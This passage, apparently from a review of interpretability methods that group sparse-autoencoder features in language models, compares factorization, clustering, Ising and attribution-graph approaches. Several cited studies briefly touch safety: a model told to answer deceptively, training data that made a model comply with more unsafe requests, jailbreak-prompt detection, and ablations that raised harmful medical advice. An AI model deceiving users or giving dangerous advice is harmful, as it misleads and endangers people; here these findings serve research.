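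The team also ran into a version of the dense-feature problem. Some features encode position, such as the corners or top edge of the image, and they often took up whole NMF components, which appeared as stripes along the border. They left these features out when fitting the components and put them back afterwards, which didn't noticeably affect the images.

The tool fits a new factorization to each image, so its components need not recur across images, whereas a behavioural mode would have to recur across inputs. The write-up also reports no scores and doesn't compare NMF with SVD. This is understandable for a design tool, but it makes it hard to tell how much the choice of NMF mattered.

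### Topic models on SAE features

The closest work on language models comes from topic modelling, which looks for themes in collections of documents. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) replaces word counts with counts of SAE features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B. For each context, it counts the tokens on which a feature exceeds the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations. The resulting matrix of contexts and features excludes weak activations.

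One of their three methods applies LDA to this matrix. If document d has N_d feature counts in total, LDA expects the count for feature j to be

N_d × (θ_d1 β_1j + θ_d2 β_2j + … + θ_dK β_Kj)

where θ_dk is the share of topic k in the document, and β_kj is the share of feature j in the topic. All of these numbers are nonnegative, so this is a probabilistic form of nonnegative matrix factorization, with topics as components.

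Zheng and colleagues compared their methods with word-based ones on eight collections, using 50 or 100 topics. A language model judged which topics best described a document, and it chose the SAE-based method over its word-based counterpart in 42 of 48 comparisons. The advantage was largest for poems, short Reddit comments and stories. On US Congress bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the feature topics had document loadings that correlated at 0.5 or more with those of a word topic, but almost none did on the poems and Reddit comments. The features therefore seem to capture groupings that word counts miss, possibly including style. On newsgroup posts, for instance, the researchers think the features captured argumentation.

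They also steered the model with a sum of the decoder directions of a topic's features, weighted by their loadings. With a sports topic and the prompt "A text about", a low strength produced text about the history of a place, while higher strengths produced text about basketball. This suggests that a component can correspond to a useful direction in the model, but it doesn't show that those features function as one unit there.

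The researchers aimed to describe documents rather than the model. They used another language model to remove features that looked spurious or irrelevant to topics, including low-level grammar features. This filtering is sensible for topic modelling, but it could remove parts of a circuit or a behavioural mode.

Another reason to be careful with such filters is that the features that help to find groups are not always the ones people can easily name. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, trained SAEs on document embeddings, which summarize a whole document in one vector, and fitted LDA to the resulting features. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the topics matched known categories. On one newsgroup collection, raising the number of active features per document from 8 to 32 increased F1 from 0.56 to 0.66 but reduced the share of features with a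 reliable natural-language label from 35% to 14%.

Joh and Yu also offer a rare comparison with a signed method, a topic model called S³ that applies ICA to the same document embeddings:

| Collection | LDA on words | ICA on embeddings | LDA on SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Web of Science | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Reuters | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

LDA on SAE features beat ICA on all three collections. This is encouraging for nonnegative methods, but the gain could come from the SAE, because the two methods also had different inputs. Running ICA or SVD on the same SAE features would separate the two explanations.

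Other papers group SAE features for topic modelling without factorizing their activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025), for example, merges the features with k-means clustering.

### What nobody seems to have tried

No published work appears to apply nonnegative CP to SAE or transcoder activations. In their August 2026 survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues count only three substantive works on interpretability. One adds multiplicative terms to an SAE so it can represent combinations of concepts, and another writes the whole transformer as a single large tensor that depends on the input.

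Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, applied CP to ordinary activations. They factored an array of prompts, token positions and hidden units, one layer at a time, and used the prompt loadings to classify prompts. This array has the third axis that the topic models lack, but its entries are raw activations, which can be positive or negative. Position also has no fixed meaning across ordinary prompts, so the components may partly reflect where words fall in the prompt.

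Researchers have also applied tensor factorization to a model's weights. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) replaced MLPs with layers that select from tens of thousands of linear maps. Each map is as large as the original MLP's output matrix, so they factorized the maps' weights to keep the number of parameters manageable. They did not use the factorization to look for features that fire together.

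The missing experiment would arrange feature activations from a dictionary shared across layers into a tensor of features, contexts and layers, then fit nonnegative CP, NMF on the stacked layers, and SVD to the same data with the same number of components. A simpler first step would be to compare NMF and SVD on the features of a single layer, but even that comparison seems to be unpublished.

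## Groups found from which features fire together

Researchers have also used many methods other than factorization to group SAE features. Most score how similar each pair of features is, then group similar ones. The score can be based on the features' directions, the text they respond to, or when they fire, and this choice strongly affects the groups.

### Groups from decoder directions

The simplest score is the cosine between two features' decoder vectors, which requires no text. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues clustered features by direction and found a group for the days of the week. The seven days form a circle in the subspace that these features span. Unlike many clustering algorithms, which assign every feature to a group, HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and leaves out isolated points. This may suit a dictionary in which many features have no close neighbors.

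A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. It rewrites each vector as a sparse, nonnegative sum of more general directions. Bart Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, found that a feature for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. This resembles the recursive step in which Shafran and colleagues wrote fine groups of neurons as sums of broader ones. A feature can belong to several groups. The members of a group share meaning but need not fire in the same texts.

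Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, ran a causal test that included clusters of this kind. They divided the activation space of GPT-2 Small into subspaces and used five tests based on known circuits. Each test changed one piece of information in a prompt, such as the previous token or the position of the sentence's subject. The researchers then replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from the changed prompt. If a single subspace holds the information, it should account for nearly all of the effect on the output. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated in one subspace. They consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory. These are the averages over the five tests:

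| Subspaces from | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| PCA (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The clusters clearly beat PCA, and on raw effects they nearly matched Huang and Hahn's method, which searches for subspaces directly. The clusters scored much lower per dimension, which suggests that the strongest effects came from the largest subspaces. The comparison may slightly favour Huang and Hahn's method, because every other method had to use its subspace sizes.

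### Groups from the text that features respond to

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* merges features by the words associated with them. It trains an SAE with 3,072 features on document embeddings, then learns a distribution over words for each feature. The average of the vectors for a feature's most likely words represents the feature's meaning, and k-means merges features with nearby averages into topics. A researcher can change the number of topics without retraining the SAE.

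In a test of the topics, a language model was given five words from one topic and one from another, and had to pick out the word that didn't belong. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Across five text collections, the language model succeeded 54% of the time with 50 merged topics, compared with 45% with topics from the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. This is good evidence that the topics are coherent. But two features can merge because they predict similar words, even if they never fire in the same document, so the result provides little evidence about modules inside a language model.

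Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compared three similarity scores on 2,048 features from GPT-2 Small. They labelled each feature by whether its typical tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture, and used each score to sort the features into ten clusters. Purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common one in their cluster, was 0.754 for decoder directions, 0.760 for graphs of the tokens that occur near one another when a feature fires, and 0.854 for simple token counts.

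Token counts had an advantage because the labels came from the same tokens. The result for decoder directions is also weaker than it looks. Letters were not the most common label in any of those clusters, and symbols were probably the most common in all ten. If so, putting every feature in a single cluster would have given the same purity.

### Clusters of features that share tokens

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features by co-activation. They used seven SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 Small, they recorded which features exceeded an activation of 1.5 on each of about two million tokens. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

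The researchers then linked pairs of features that scored above a cutoff and treated each connected set as a cluster. They set the cutoff separately for each SAE so that the largest cluster had no more than 200 features. In Gemma, they also had to exclude special tokens such as the one that begins every text, because many features fired on it, which created strong but uninformative links.

Jaccard similarity corrects for features that fire almost everywhere, but it can miss hierarchies. If a general feature fires on 10,000 tokens and a specific one fires on 100 of these, their similarity is only 0.01, even though the specific feature never fires without the general one.

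Some clusters were easy to interpret. In GPT-2 Small, one contained features for the days of the week and another measured how far into a web address a token was. A cluster of five features separated different uses of "how", such as "How did you guys meet?" and "how difficult this issue is". Ambiguous cases activated several of these features at once. The Gemma clusters were generally harder to interpret.

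Some clusters also lacked features that seemed to belong in them. The cluster for months lacked May, although the SAE had a feature for it. A Gemma cluster for number words lacked "one". The feature for "one" aligned closely with a direction that the researchers had found for number words, but it rarely fired with the others. The researchers suspect feature absorption. Decoder directions could have linked this feature to the group when co-activation did not, so it may be worth combining the two signals.

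Co-activation became less common as the SAEs grew. Some decline is expected, because if 30 features are active per token, going from 768 to 49,152 features makes two unrelated features of average frequency 4,096 times less likely to fire together. But pairs that fired together more often than chance also became less common. Clusters became smaller too, though their sizes are a little hard to compare because the cutoff varied between SAEs.

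Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might represent a red circle with one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a large SAE can have a single feature for "red circle". If that is right, a token-level factorization has fewer groups to find in a wide dictionary. Groups that extend over a whole text might be less affected, since their members don't need to fire on the same token.

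### Communities of features that share texts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used groups of features to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would learn from a set of training data. Their SAE had about 65,000 features. For each feature, they recorded whether it fired in each text sample, then scored every pair by normalized mutual information:

NMI(g, h) = MI(g, h) / √(H(g) H(h))

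Here MI measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reveals about the other, and each H measures how uncertain a feature's firing is on its own. The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together.

The researchers kept the top 1% of pairs as links in a graph and used the Leiden algorithm to search for communities with more links inside them than chance would predict. Removing communities with fewer than four features left 814 groups. Because the 1% cutoff is relative, it would keep about 21 million links even if no features were related. Repeating the analysis on a shuffled record would show how many communities appear by chance.

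They applied the groups to nearly 260,000 pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and measured whether each group's features fired more in the preferred responses. They then trained the model on these preferences and measured how each group's activity changed in the model's own responses. Predictions based on the preference data explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). The predictions also correctly suggested that the data would teach the model to comply with more unsafe requests.

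The result is impressive for the whole procedure, but it doesn't test the grouping. The study doesn't seem to have compared the groups with single features or random groups of the same size, which might have predicted the changes just as well. It does show that groups based on shared texts can be useful for studying behaviour that extends over a whole response.

### When features exclude one another

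These methods mostly look for features that fire together, but some features belong in the same group because they don't fire together. Huang and Hahn point out that if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't also be Bob. A model may therefore have something like a variable for the subject, with a separate feature for each possible value.

They tested this idea by training a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature from each group active at a time. The network learned to represent the two groups at right angles to each other, with overlapping directions within each group. In this case, decoder directions would reveal the groups, while co-activation on single tokens would link only features from different groups.

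*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem for concepts that vary continuously. A manifold here is a curve or surface in activation space where each point represents a different value of the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, temperatures on a line and colours on a curved surface. The model seems to use these shapes. When the researchers moved its activations gradually from one value to the next, the probabilities of related words also changed smoothly.

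An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- In capture, the same small set of features fires everywhere on the manifold, and their activations act as coordinates.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own patch, like a tile, and rarely fires with the others.
- In dilution, several features fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. There are many more features than capture would need.

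The paper proves that a dictionary can capture a manifold if a few of its decoder vectors span the manifold's subspace and no two vectors in the dictionary are too similar. If the subspace has k dimensions, the cosine between any two vectors must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. The theorem assumes an idealized encoder that can use negative coefficients. An ordinary SAE cannot use negative coefficients, so it needs at least three features to cover a full circle centred on its offset b_dec, even though the circle spans only two dimensions.

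### The Ising method

To find features that belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues convert each activation to an on/off value s, with +1 for on and −1 for off. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σ J_ij sᵢs_j)

The second sum runs over every pair of features. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. J_ij is the direct link between features i and j after accounting for all the others. If features A and C fire together only because each fires with B, the link between A and C is zero.

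The case of two features shows how J differs from mutual information. It is then

J = ¼ ln[(P(both on) × P(both off)) / (P(only the first on) × P(only the second on))]

J is positive if the features tend to fire together, zero if they are independent and negative if they exclude one another. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together, J tends to minus infinity, so the fit needs a penalty to keep it finite. Their normalized mutual information (NMI) is about 0.002, because each feature is almost always off whether or not the other is on. An NMI graph built from counts of shared tokens would therefore probably miss the tiles of a shattered manifold.

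The researchers group features by the absolute value of J, so exclusion counts as much as co-activation. The signs then help to show how the SAE represents the manifold:

| | Number of features | Links within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | About one per dimension | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Mixed |

The test of the method used 48 planted manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds. The SAEs had 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. A compact group of features covered each manifold best when the limit was about four active features, while the Ising links separated the manifolds most clearly when it was about 8 to 16. The second range seems more natural, since four of these manifolds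 take up about ten dimensions on average. Even outside the capture regime, the recovered groups reproduced the planted shapes.

### Manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each known manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how much of its shape the features could reproduce. The fit kept improving even when the number of features was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, which points to dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work, describes two features at opposite ends of the temperature manifold, one for cold weather and one for extreme heat.

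Different SAEs split the manifolds into different features, but their activations matched much more closely on points from a single manifold than on random text. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' earlier finding that unstable features can still span a reproducible subspace.

The study also compared five ways of scoring pairs of features. The Ising links and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does) most clearly separated the features for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths did not. However, the comparison used only nine features, three from each manifold. Huang and Hahn's better results with clusters of SAE features suggest it is too early to dismiss decoder directions.

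When the researchers applied the Ising method without labels to an SAE with 32,768 features, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't known about, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. The researchers call the method a workaround and consider it unreliable because some features respond to several things at once.

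Rare features create another difficulty. This SAE had 64 active features per token, so an average feature fires on about 0.2% of tokens. Two unrelated features would share about four tokens in a sample of one million. By chance, about 2% of such pairs would share none, or roughly 12 million of the 537 million possible pairs. Ten million tokens would be enough to avoid most of these false exclusions for average features, but much rarer features would need more.

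### What tiling means for NMF

NMF is likely to separate the features of a shattered manifold. Suppose that a calendar mentions Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday once each:

| | Monday feature | Tuesday feature | Wednesday feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum over the text | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the token level, NMF needs three components, each with one feature. Summing over the text puts all three features in a single row, so one component is enough.

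Pooling only helps if the same texts contain different parts of the manifold. If each text mentions only one day of the week, the pooled record has as many separate components as the token record. Days may often appear together in timetables and news reports. Temperature could be harder, since an article about a heatwave is unlikely to mention frost. Pooling would then give separate groups for hot and cold weather, which may be useful, but neither would cover the whole manifold.

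Dilution causes a subtler problem. Suppose four features cover temperatures from cold to hot, and neighbours overlap:

| | Cold | Cool | Warm | Hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Clarke and colleagues' method could put all four features in one cluster, because each one is linked to the next. NMF can't describe the chain with one component, because a component's features must keep the same proportions on every token. The matrix has rank 3, and the best single component accounts for only 57% of its squared size, or 22% for a similar chain of ten features. A connected cluster can therefore be a poor candidate for a component, and a factorization that doesn't recover it isn't necessarily wrong.

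Under even capture, the factorization doesn't produce a single component, because the same features fire at every point but in proportions that change with position. Using on/off values removes this variation and leaves one component. This is the opposite of the earlier example, where on/off pooling made two overlapping groups harder to recover.

One possible solution is to find the tiles with the Ising method, sum their activations into one column per manifold, and then apply NMF to pooled contexts. The Ising step would handle exclusion within a concept, and NMF would look for concepts that occur together. Nobody seems to have tried this.

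### Features that belong to several groups

Unlike NMF, most of the clustering methods above don't allow groups to overlap. This could matter, for example, for a cluster that Clarke and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, which fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". One feature, the hub, is active in all of these phrases, and other features distinguish between them. For "many of", the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, while for "almost all of" the order is reversed.

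Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| | Hub | "Some of" feature | "All of" feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| some of | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| many of | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| almost all of | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| all of | 1 | 0 | 1 |

NMF has a unique solution here with two components, whose feature loadings are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The hub feature belongs to both components, and the token loadings show where each phrase falls between "some" and "all". Hard clustering would group the three features correctly but leave out these relationships.

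The days-of-the-week cluster in GPT-2 Small also has a hub. Viewed alone, the hub looks like another feature for Tuesday. In fact, it fires alongside each of the seven day features when the word has no space before it. With two days, the record looks like this:

| | Hub | Monday feature | Tuesday feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, no space | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday, no space | 1 | 0 | 1 |
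| Monday, with space | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday, with space | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 3, and its only exact NMF with three components gives each feature its own component. The cluster exists because the hub connects the days, but fewer than three components can't reproduce the matrix exactly. So overlap doesn't always make NMF a better choice than clustering.

Year features in Llama 3.1 8B are further evidence that real groups overlap. Most of the SAEs had features for the decade and features for the last digit of a year, so a feature for years ending in 7 belongs with every decade. The strongest causal evidence is still the experiment in which Shafran and colleagues amplified the neurons shared by all seven weekdays.

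Some of the overlap between categories may come from the SAE. Clarke and colleagues found a similar "of" cluster in a sparser SAE, with 22 active features per token instead of about 80, and its categories were much more distinct. They also found that most features in these clusters still made sense individually. They did not switch the clusters off to see how the model's output changed, a test that researchers have applied to other co-activation modules.

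### Building groups into the dictionary

Another approach is to learn groups while training the dictionary. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a method that replaces single features with blocks. A block is a small set of directions that spans a subspace. The encoder produces a list of coordinates z_b for each block b, and the simplest version keeps only the blocks with the longest lists:

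x̂ = Σ D_b z_b, summed over the k blocks with the largest ‖z_b‖

All the directions in a chosen block can be active at once, so the method doesn't need to divide a curved shape into tiles. On artificial data with planted manifolds, it recovered the shapes much more accurately than an SAE did, even when the researchers picked the SAE's best directions for each manifold and used as many as a block contains.

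They also trained the method on the vision model DINOv3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. In DINOv3, they estimated how many dimensions each of 32,000 blocks actually used by computing its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Blocks could use up to 16 dimensions but rarely exceeded a stable rank of 4, and most concepts appeared to have between two and four dimensions. In the image generator, moving through a single block produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

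These results don't cover language models, where concepts may have different shapes. A block groups the directions that describe one concept, while an NMF component could group separate concepts that often occur together, such as legal vocabulary and formal style. Fel and colleagues found that removing the ReLU improved block recovery, but without it a block's coordinates can be negative, so plain NMF can't use them. The length ‖z_b‖ is never negative, so NMF could instead be applied to a record of block lengths across contexts, with each manifold in a single column.

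## Whether the groups are circuits: attribution and intervention

Most of the feature groups described so far come from records of when features fire. These records can't show whether the features influence one another or whether the model's output depends on them. Two features may fire together only because both respond to the same word, and a feature may fire without affecting the output.

### Firing without an effect

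NMF components don't show which features cause a model's answer. Suppose features A and B always have the same activation. In one model, the strength of the answer is twice the activation of B, and in another it is twice the activation of A. Both models have the same activations and answers on every text, so NMF puts A and B in one component in both cases. But removing A doesn't change the first model's answer, while it removes the second's.

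Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Data from ordinary text show how the output responds only to the kinds of activation change that occur in that text. If an intervention changes the activations in some other direction, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Removing A and B together avoids the problem because they also rise and fall together in ordinary text. This modestly supports intervening on whole groups, but it doesn't show which members matter.

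One example uses Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked the features by how closely their activations were associated with the model's answers. Ablating the top-ranked feature (setting it to zero) barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 35% to 40%, although this changed the activation vectors only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates that a lower-ranked feature can have a larger effect than the top-ranked one, but not how often this happens.

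The gradient of the output predicts the effects of ablations better than association does. It measures how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly, and multiplying it by the activation estimates the feature's total effect, or attribution. Across four models, Guo and colleagues found that this estimate gave the correct sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions based on association were correct for only 17% to 35%, partly because they used only the last token. They therefore predicted no effect for features that fired earlier, which the researchers counted as wrong.

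Features that carry information about a behaviour may also differ from those that drive it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer True or False deceptively. Of the 100 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered True or False every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

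### Modules that steer factual answers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested whether co-activation groups affect a model's output. They used Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of 16,384 features for each layer, and found modules in one prompt at a time:

1. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest on at least one token.
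2. Link two features in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Remove dense features, here those that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as a module.

The correlation threshold is less strict than it looks, because two features that each fire on only one token in the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1 if that token is the same. The links run from earlier layers to later ones, but the calculation doesn't test whether one feature influences the other. Many links probably join features that represent the same information at successive layers. If so, a module matches features across layers as much as it groups different ones.

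Each task combined a concept with a relation. For example, one prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then asked for the capital of China. The tasks covered ten countries with three relations (capital, currency and language), 11 English words to translate into three languages, and eight verbs with five relations, such as past tense and antonym. Gemma answered all of them correctly. In each prompt, typically only two or three modules strongly affected the output when ablated.

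To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablated the module for one concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the module for another. Replacing China with Nigeria in a question about the capital made the model answer "Abuja". Replacing the capital relation with the language relation as well made it answer "English". They counted a trial as successful if the model gave the right answer to the altered question. They worded these prompts differently from those used to find the modules.

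| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are impressive, especially those where both parts change, because they suggest that the model can combine separately identified modules. The verb results are much weaker. Changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked, while changing it to "first letter" worked 81% of the time. Amplifying the module for "sink" sometimes produced the past tense of another verb, such as "sought" or "slid", so the module may represent words beginning with S.

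Steering with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time on country facts. Grouping adds 10 to 15 percentage points, but a single feature is enough in most cases. The comparison doesn't show whether another group of the same size would do as well.

Country modules were quite specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% for other country facts and for verbs, and at 93% for translation. Ablating verb modules reduced accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks, so those modules seem to include features the model needs more generally.

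The main limitation is that the researchers chose the modules by hand. For country facts, they picked modules whose ablation changed the output in the expected way. For the other tasks, they often combined several modules, and for verbs they used whichever version steered best. The success rates therefore show that some co-activation modules have predictable effects, but not that a typical one does. Feature descriptions couldn't replace this selection, because no feature in the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

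Another limit is the small set of templated prompts. The country always plays the same part in a template, so a module may depend on that sentence pattern more than its name suggests. The method also worked less well with transcoders, where translation steering succeeded only about 27% of the time. Finally, the modules leave out the dense features, even though ablating those features made the model's text incoherent.

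These experiments provide good evidence that some modules affect the output, but they don't identify circuits. Identifying a circuit would require showing that a module's earlier features cause its later ones to fire.

### Attribution graphs and supernodes

Another approach traces the causal connections first and groups the features afterwards. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. They also hold the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activation multiplied by a constant, much as in the earlier transcoder formula.

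The package *circuit-tracer* calculates these effects for the active features, the input tokens and the possible output tokens. It also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The resulting graph can contain thousands of features, even for a short prompt. Researchers therefore merge features with similar roles into supernodes, and doing this by hand can take one or two hours.

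The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its graph has supernodes for Dallas, Texas, capitals and the output "Austin". Texas is an intermediate step that does not appear in the prompt. Features in one supernode can fire on different tokens, as long as they play a similar part in producing the answer.

Attribution graphs are approximations, and ablating a feature can have effects they don't predict. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. In five public pairs of SAEs on adjacent layers, ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The standard graph assumes that the same features stay active, so it misses any that switch on, which accounted for most of its error. For one pair, the median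 error fell from 74% of the true change to 12% when Li used the graph's predictions to choose the active features again.

However, in a test of subject–verb agreement, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's own output would change. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation vector than actually occurred in the model. This may be another reason to prefer groups to single features, if the switching is mostly between features with similar roles.

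### Automatic supernodes

Several methods now build supernodes automatically. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by comparing their attribution profiles. A profile consists of how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each likely output token. The experiments use MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B instead of SAE features, but the same calculation works for both.

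For each prompt, the method computes the cosine similarity between two units' input profiles and between their output profiles. It replaces negative similarities with zero, takes the harmonic mean of the two values, and averages the result over prompts. Two units with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score only 0.18, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.5. Units whose outputs have opposite effects score zero.

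Spectral clustering then groups the neurons. It takes a few eigenvectors of a matrix based on these scores, uses them as coordinates for the neurons, and runs k-means on those coordinates. Like SVD followed by rotation, it first finds a useful space and then uses another method to find the groups within it.

With 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, whereas 10% did when k-means was applied directly to the profiles. The clusters were also much more even in size than those from k-means, but they weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart, was only 0.19, compared with 0.02 for k-means.

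Interventions suggest that some of the clusters affect the model's answers. On the Dallas prompt, ablating a "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%. Ablating a cluster for capital cities made the model answer "Texas". Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. Ablating a cluster of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though it also raised the rate of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Ablating another cluster reduced harmful answers to zero, but that cluster seems to support instruction-following in general.

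Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead test each feature on four or five additional prompts about the same concepts. They then use fixed rules to classify the feature by what makes it fire. It might detect one word, represent a broader concept or a relation, or promote a particular output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

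The researchers tested the supernodes in Gemma 2 2B by trying to swap one answer for another. For US states, they suppressed one state's supernodes and amplified another's, then checked whether the model output the second state's capital. As a control, they used the same number of random features at each layer.

| Questions | Supernodes | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals of US states | 73% | 1% |
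| Authors of books | 78% | 0% |
| Founders of companies | 42% | 8% |
| First names of painters | 19% | 1% |

In 49 swaps to Texas, automatic supernodes for Texas succeeded 40 times and human-made ones 38 times. The supernodes for the original state were automatic in both cases, because human-made ones existed only for Texas. Choosing the most influential features without grouping them succeeded only six times, so grouping seems to add something beyond the importance of individual features. But these figures are for the best combination of supernodes and the best strength for each pair. Some supernodes also directly promote the answer, and swapping those is a weaker test of the circuit than swapping an intermediate step.

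A simpler method is to ask a language model to group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five pieces of text and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with 585.

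Each supernode's score was how accurately a language model, given the supernode's description in a separate prompt, could pick which of ten features belonged to it. Accuracy was 81% to 83% when the method's groups were about as large as the human-made ones, compared with 67% for the human-made groups and 22% for random groups. This test favours the method because it checks whether descriptions match, and the method forms its groups from descriptions. The method also found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions, which is better evidence for it. Ablating these supernodes generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

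The method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features, so it could group two features with similar descriptions together even if they have different roles. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes another automatic method, which found supernodes similar to the human-made ones for the Dallas example, but this evidence is only qualitative.

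No study has yet compared these methods directly. Birardi and Paulo say they used random controls because the field has no standard clustering method to compare with.

### A case where SVD works well

Singular value decomposition can help find the parts of a circuit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to gradients with respect to a model's weights. Their method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices. It doesn't use SAE features.

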